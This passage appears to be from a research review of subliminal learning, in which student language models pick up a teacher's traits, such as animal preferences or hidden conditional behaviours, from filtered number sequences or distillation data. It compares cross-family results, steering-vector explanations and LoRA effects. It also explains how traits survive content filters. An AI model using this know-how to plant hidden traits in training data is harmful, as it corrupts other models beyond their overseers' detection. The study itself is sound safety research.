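| Teacher and student | Trait | Training data | Student with a different base | Student with the same base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5 | Favorite animal | 10,000 number sequences | No reliable rise | Clear rise |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, both directions | Favorite animal | 10,000 number sequences | 14% of students above every control | 97% (Pythia), 86% (OLMo) |
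| Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-8B | Favorite animal | 1,000,000 number sequences | A few percent name the cat | 57–80% |
| Qwen3.6 to Nemotron | Letter counting | 11,000 answers to instructions | 9.5% (control 9.3%) | 44.1–59.8% (untrained 27.3%) |

These results conflict less than their summaries suggest. The positive results come from experiments that could detect small effects because they used either thousands of students or a hundred times as much data. The Nemotron test had 3,300 questions, so sampling error alone could hide a gain of about a point. Complex traits can also need a lot of data to transfer, even when the teacher and student share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences began to do this only after about 3.4 million examples.

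The tests also differ in their tokenizers. Pythia and OLMo split text in similar ways, but Qwen and Llama don't, so a Llama student learns a different sequence of tokens than Qwen would from the same list of numbers. No test varies only the tokenizer. The fine-tuning method is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the positive results for both Pythia and Llama come from low-rank fine-tuning, which Dubiński and colleagues also used.

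Traits cross between model families more easily when the teacher writes ordinary text, perhaps partly because the text still contains words related to the trait. Feng and colleagues examined a published dataset whose teacher had been prompted to favor Catholicism. A filter had removed answers that mentioned it, but about one in 200 of the remaining answers contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they regenerated the data with a stricter filter, low-rank students named Catholicism about half as often. This test used one seed, but it suggests that some transfer between families depends on meaning that any model could pick up.

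### Transfer through word probabilities

The gap between the same and different base models nearly disappears when students learn from the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, the student continued ordinary documents, and the teacher gave its probability for every possible next word. The student then trained to match those probabilities. Although the researchers removed text that mentioned the target animal, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Pythia and OLMo models and of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In 13 of the pairs, a teacher from a different model transmitted the preference more strongly than a teacher built on the student's own base model.

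This signal is much less hidden than a list of numbers. The text may not contain the word "bear", but the teacher's probabilities cover it, and the word means the same in both models. One experiment tested how much this mattered by training only on the teacher's ten most likely words at each position and excluding 43 animal names. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

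The same contrast appears between class outputs and auxiliary outputs in the MNIST experiments. The 26 successful pairs are therefore good evidence that distillation can spread a preference between models, but weaker evidence that it can transfer a model-specific signal between them.

### Steering directions

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation of why number sequences work mainly on copies of the teacher. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a language model's internal activations, pushes its behavior toward some trait. They compute one for the teacher by averaging the difference in activations with and without the prompt that gives it the trait:

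$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $x$ is a request for numbers. After fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers, the student's activations shifted in a similar direction. When Blank and colleagues reversed the student's shift along its own learned direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. Almost none of the trait transferred when they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher while it wrote the numbers.

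Adding such a vector has some effects that any reader would understand, such as more talk of cats, and others peculiar to the model, such as a slight preference for some numbers. Filtering removes the understandable effects but leaves the model-specific ones. A copy of the teacher can fit the altered numbers by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

A linear sketch shows what could go wrong in a different model, though Blank and colleagues don't present the argument this way. Let $N$ and $A$ be the matrices that turn the teacher's activations into scores for numbers and for animals. Its vector $v$ changes the number scores by $Nv$ and the animal scores by $Av$. A student with matrices $N'$ and $A'$ learns a vector $v'$ that has the same effect on the numbers:

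$$N'v' = Nv.$$

If the student has the same matrices and the numbers are informative enough to determine $v'$, then $v' = v$ and the student acquires the preference. With unrelated matrices, $A'v'$ could favor any animal or none. The student also acquires the preference if $N' = NR$ and $A' = AR$ for some invertible matrix $R$, because then $v' = R^{-1}v$ and $A'v' = Av$. The preference can therefore transfer between models that arrange their features differently, as long as numbers and animals are related in the same way inside both.

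Blank and colleagues tested model specificity with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. For each of ten traits, they added a model's own steering vector to that model and measured how much better it predicted text from a teacher with the trait:

$$\frac{\text{loss without steering} - \text{loss with steering}}{\text{loss without steering}}.$$

Steering helped most reliably when the same model had written the text. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, as the explanation implies. But vectors from two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and one to reason at length, helped on each other's text.

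OLMo's vectors made no difference to its predictions of Qwen's unfiltered text, which expressed the trait openly. This result doesn't fit the explanation as well, because if a vector for loving cats has effects that any model shares, it should help predict another model's enthusiasm for cats. The test also measures prediction without training a student, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

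Steering vectors probably don't account for all hidden transfer either. A vector that Dubiński and colleagues optimized directly for letter counting scored 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for their best student. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training data, the vector scored 0% and the student 11.1%. Hadley and Gultepe also found that students resembled a steered model only if the teacher had been steered, not if it had been prompted. This conflicts with the results of Blank and colleagues, who used prompted teachers but mostly different models.

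Hadley and Gultepe propose that nearly random connections in the weights carry the signal. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. If meaningful links between animals and numbers carried the signal, noise should have weakened it. Their explanation is compatible with the one based on steering vectors, since random connections could determine how a steering vector affects numbers. Giving the teacher and student different noise would test more directly whether they need to share those connections.

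### Is low-rank fine-tuning responsible?

Most of these experiments don't adjust all of a model's weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the correction can act along at most $r$ directions. The rank $r$ is typically between 1 and 256, far below the thousands of directions in a full matrix. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction.

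Nief and colleagues claim that hidden trait transfer is an artifact of this method. They trained Qwen students on 10,000 number sequences, with six separately generated datasets for each setting. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, while preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained.

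Transfer also depended on the system prompt. With the standard Qwen system prompt in both training and testing, the best student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers. Without that prompt in testing, the same student mentioned them in only 12.9%.

Feng and colleagues attribute the rise and fall of transfer with rank to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily up to rank 256. The table shows how often some of their students named the teacher's animal. A weight penalty discourages large changes to the weights.

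| Animal | Number sequences | Fine-tuning | Named the animal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank 8 | 62 |
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank 128 | 0 |
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank 128 with a weight penalty | 78 |
| Cat | 25,800 | Rank 1 | 87 |
| Cat | 25,800 | All weights | 3 |
| Owl | 250,000 | Rank 256 | 96 |
| Owl | 1,000,000 | All weights | 86 |

Training all the weights does transfer the preference, but it takes far more data. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times was not an adequate substitute for new ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for an animal is a simple change to the model, and that a student has to learn this change when it has few directions available or too many examples to memorize. An unconstrained student can fit a small set of numbers in other ways. In the students with lower ranks, one or two directions in each matrix carried nearly all of the preference.

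*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* provides independent evidence that transfer requires neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Pythia-160M students acquired preferences when the researchers trained all the weights with plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues had found transfer only when they used both LoRA and an adaptive optimizer. Plain gradient descent needs a much higher learning rate than Adam and, in Feng and colleagues' tests, more distinct examples.

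The strong version of the artifact claim is therefore wrong, but LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce. Feng and colleagues also chose learning rates by how strongly the trait appeared. When they instead chose rates by how well the student predicted new number sequences, preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank. One complex trait, answering in French after a female name, didn't transfer at all when they trained every weight. Ordinary fine-tuning may produce much less transfer than these experiments did.

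### Compared with architecture-specific distilled images

Distilled images and number sequences that carry hidden traits both work best on networks like the one that produced them. Both can keep some effect on other networks, but the number sequences lose much more of it. Trajectory-matching images made with a ConvNet keep about two thirds of their above-chance accuracy when used to train a ResNet18, while the Llama student probably acquired less than a tenth of the preference that the Qwen student did from number sequences.

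Part of that difference may come from content that any network can use. Several architectures can recognize most trajectory-matching images, and the images' labels are correct, whereas filtered numbers have no apparent connection to a trait such as a preference for cats. When the data does contain something with a shared meaning, such as the probability of the word "bear" or a suggestive phrase in an answer, traits also transfer more easily between different models.

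Models need to share more than an architecture for hidden traits to transfer well. Preferences transferred only weakly between two Pythia models with the same architecture but different initial weights and data order, and changing the architecture as well weakened transfer only slightly more. The closest parallel in dataset distillation is the work on frozen pre-trained vision models, where images distilled using one model often worked poorly for another with the same architecture.

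In both cases, training settings can also hide or exaggerate an effect. Better settings removed part of the ResNets' deficit on distilled images, and the right learning rate or more data made preferences appear in students that had seemed unaffected. A single failed test on a new network is therefore weak evidence.

Similar learned representations might explain when both kinds of data transfer. In the linear sketch, a preference transfers if numbers and animals are related in the same way inside both models. Distilled images should likewise be useful for training another network if it relates them to real images in the same way as the original network. Among pre-trained vision models, distilled images transferred better between pairs with more similar representations. For hidden traits, accuracy in small MNIST networks fell as their features became less similar, and Dubiński and colleagues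 cite two other studies of alignment between teacher and student. None of the experiments described here applies the same measure of similarity to both kinds of data, so a common explanation remains a hypothesis.

Similarity between models can't fully explain transfer, because transfer often differs by direction and similarity doesn't. Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Images distilled with DINO-v2 worked better on EVA-02 than images distilled with EVA-02 did on DINO-v2. A good test would measure the similarity of many pairs of language models, estimate how well each model teaches and learns in general, and check whether similarity still predicts the remaining variation in transfer. The Pythia checkpoints are weak evidence that it would, because the formula for transfer between them needed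 a correction for how close together they were in training.
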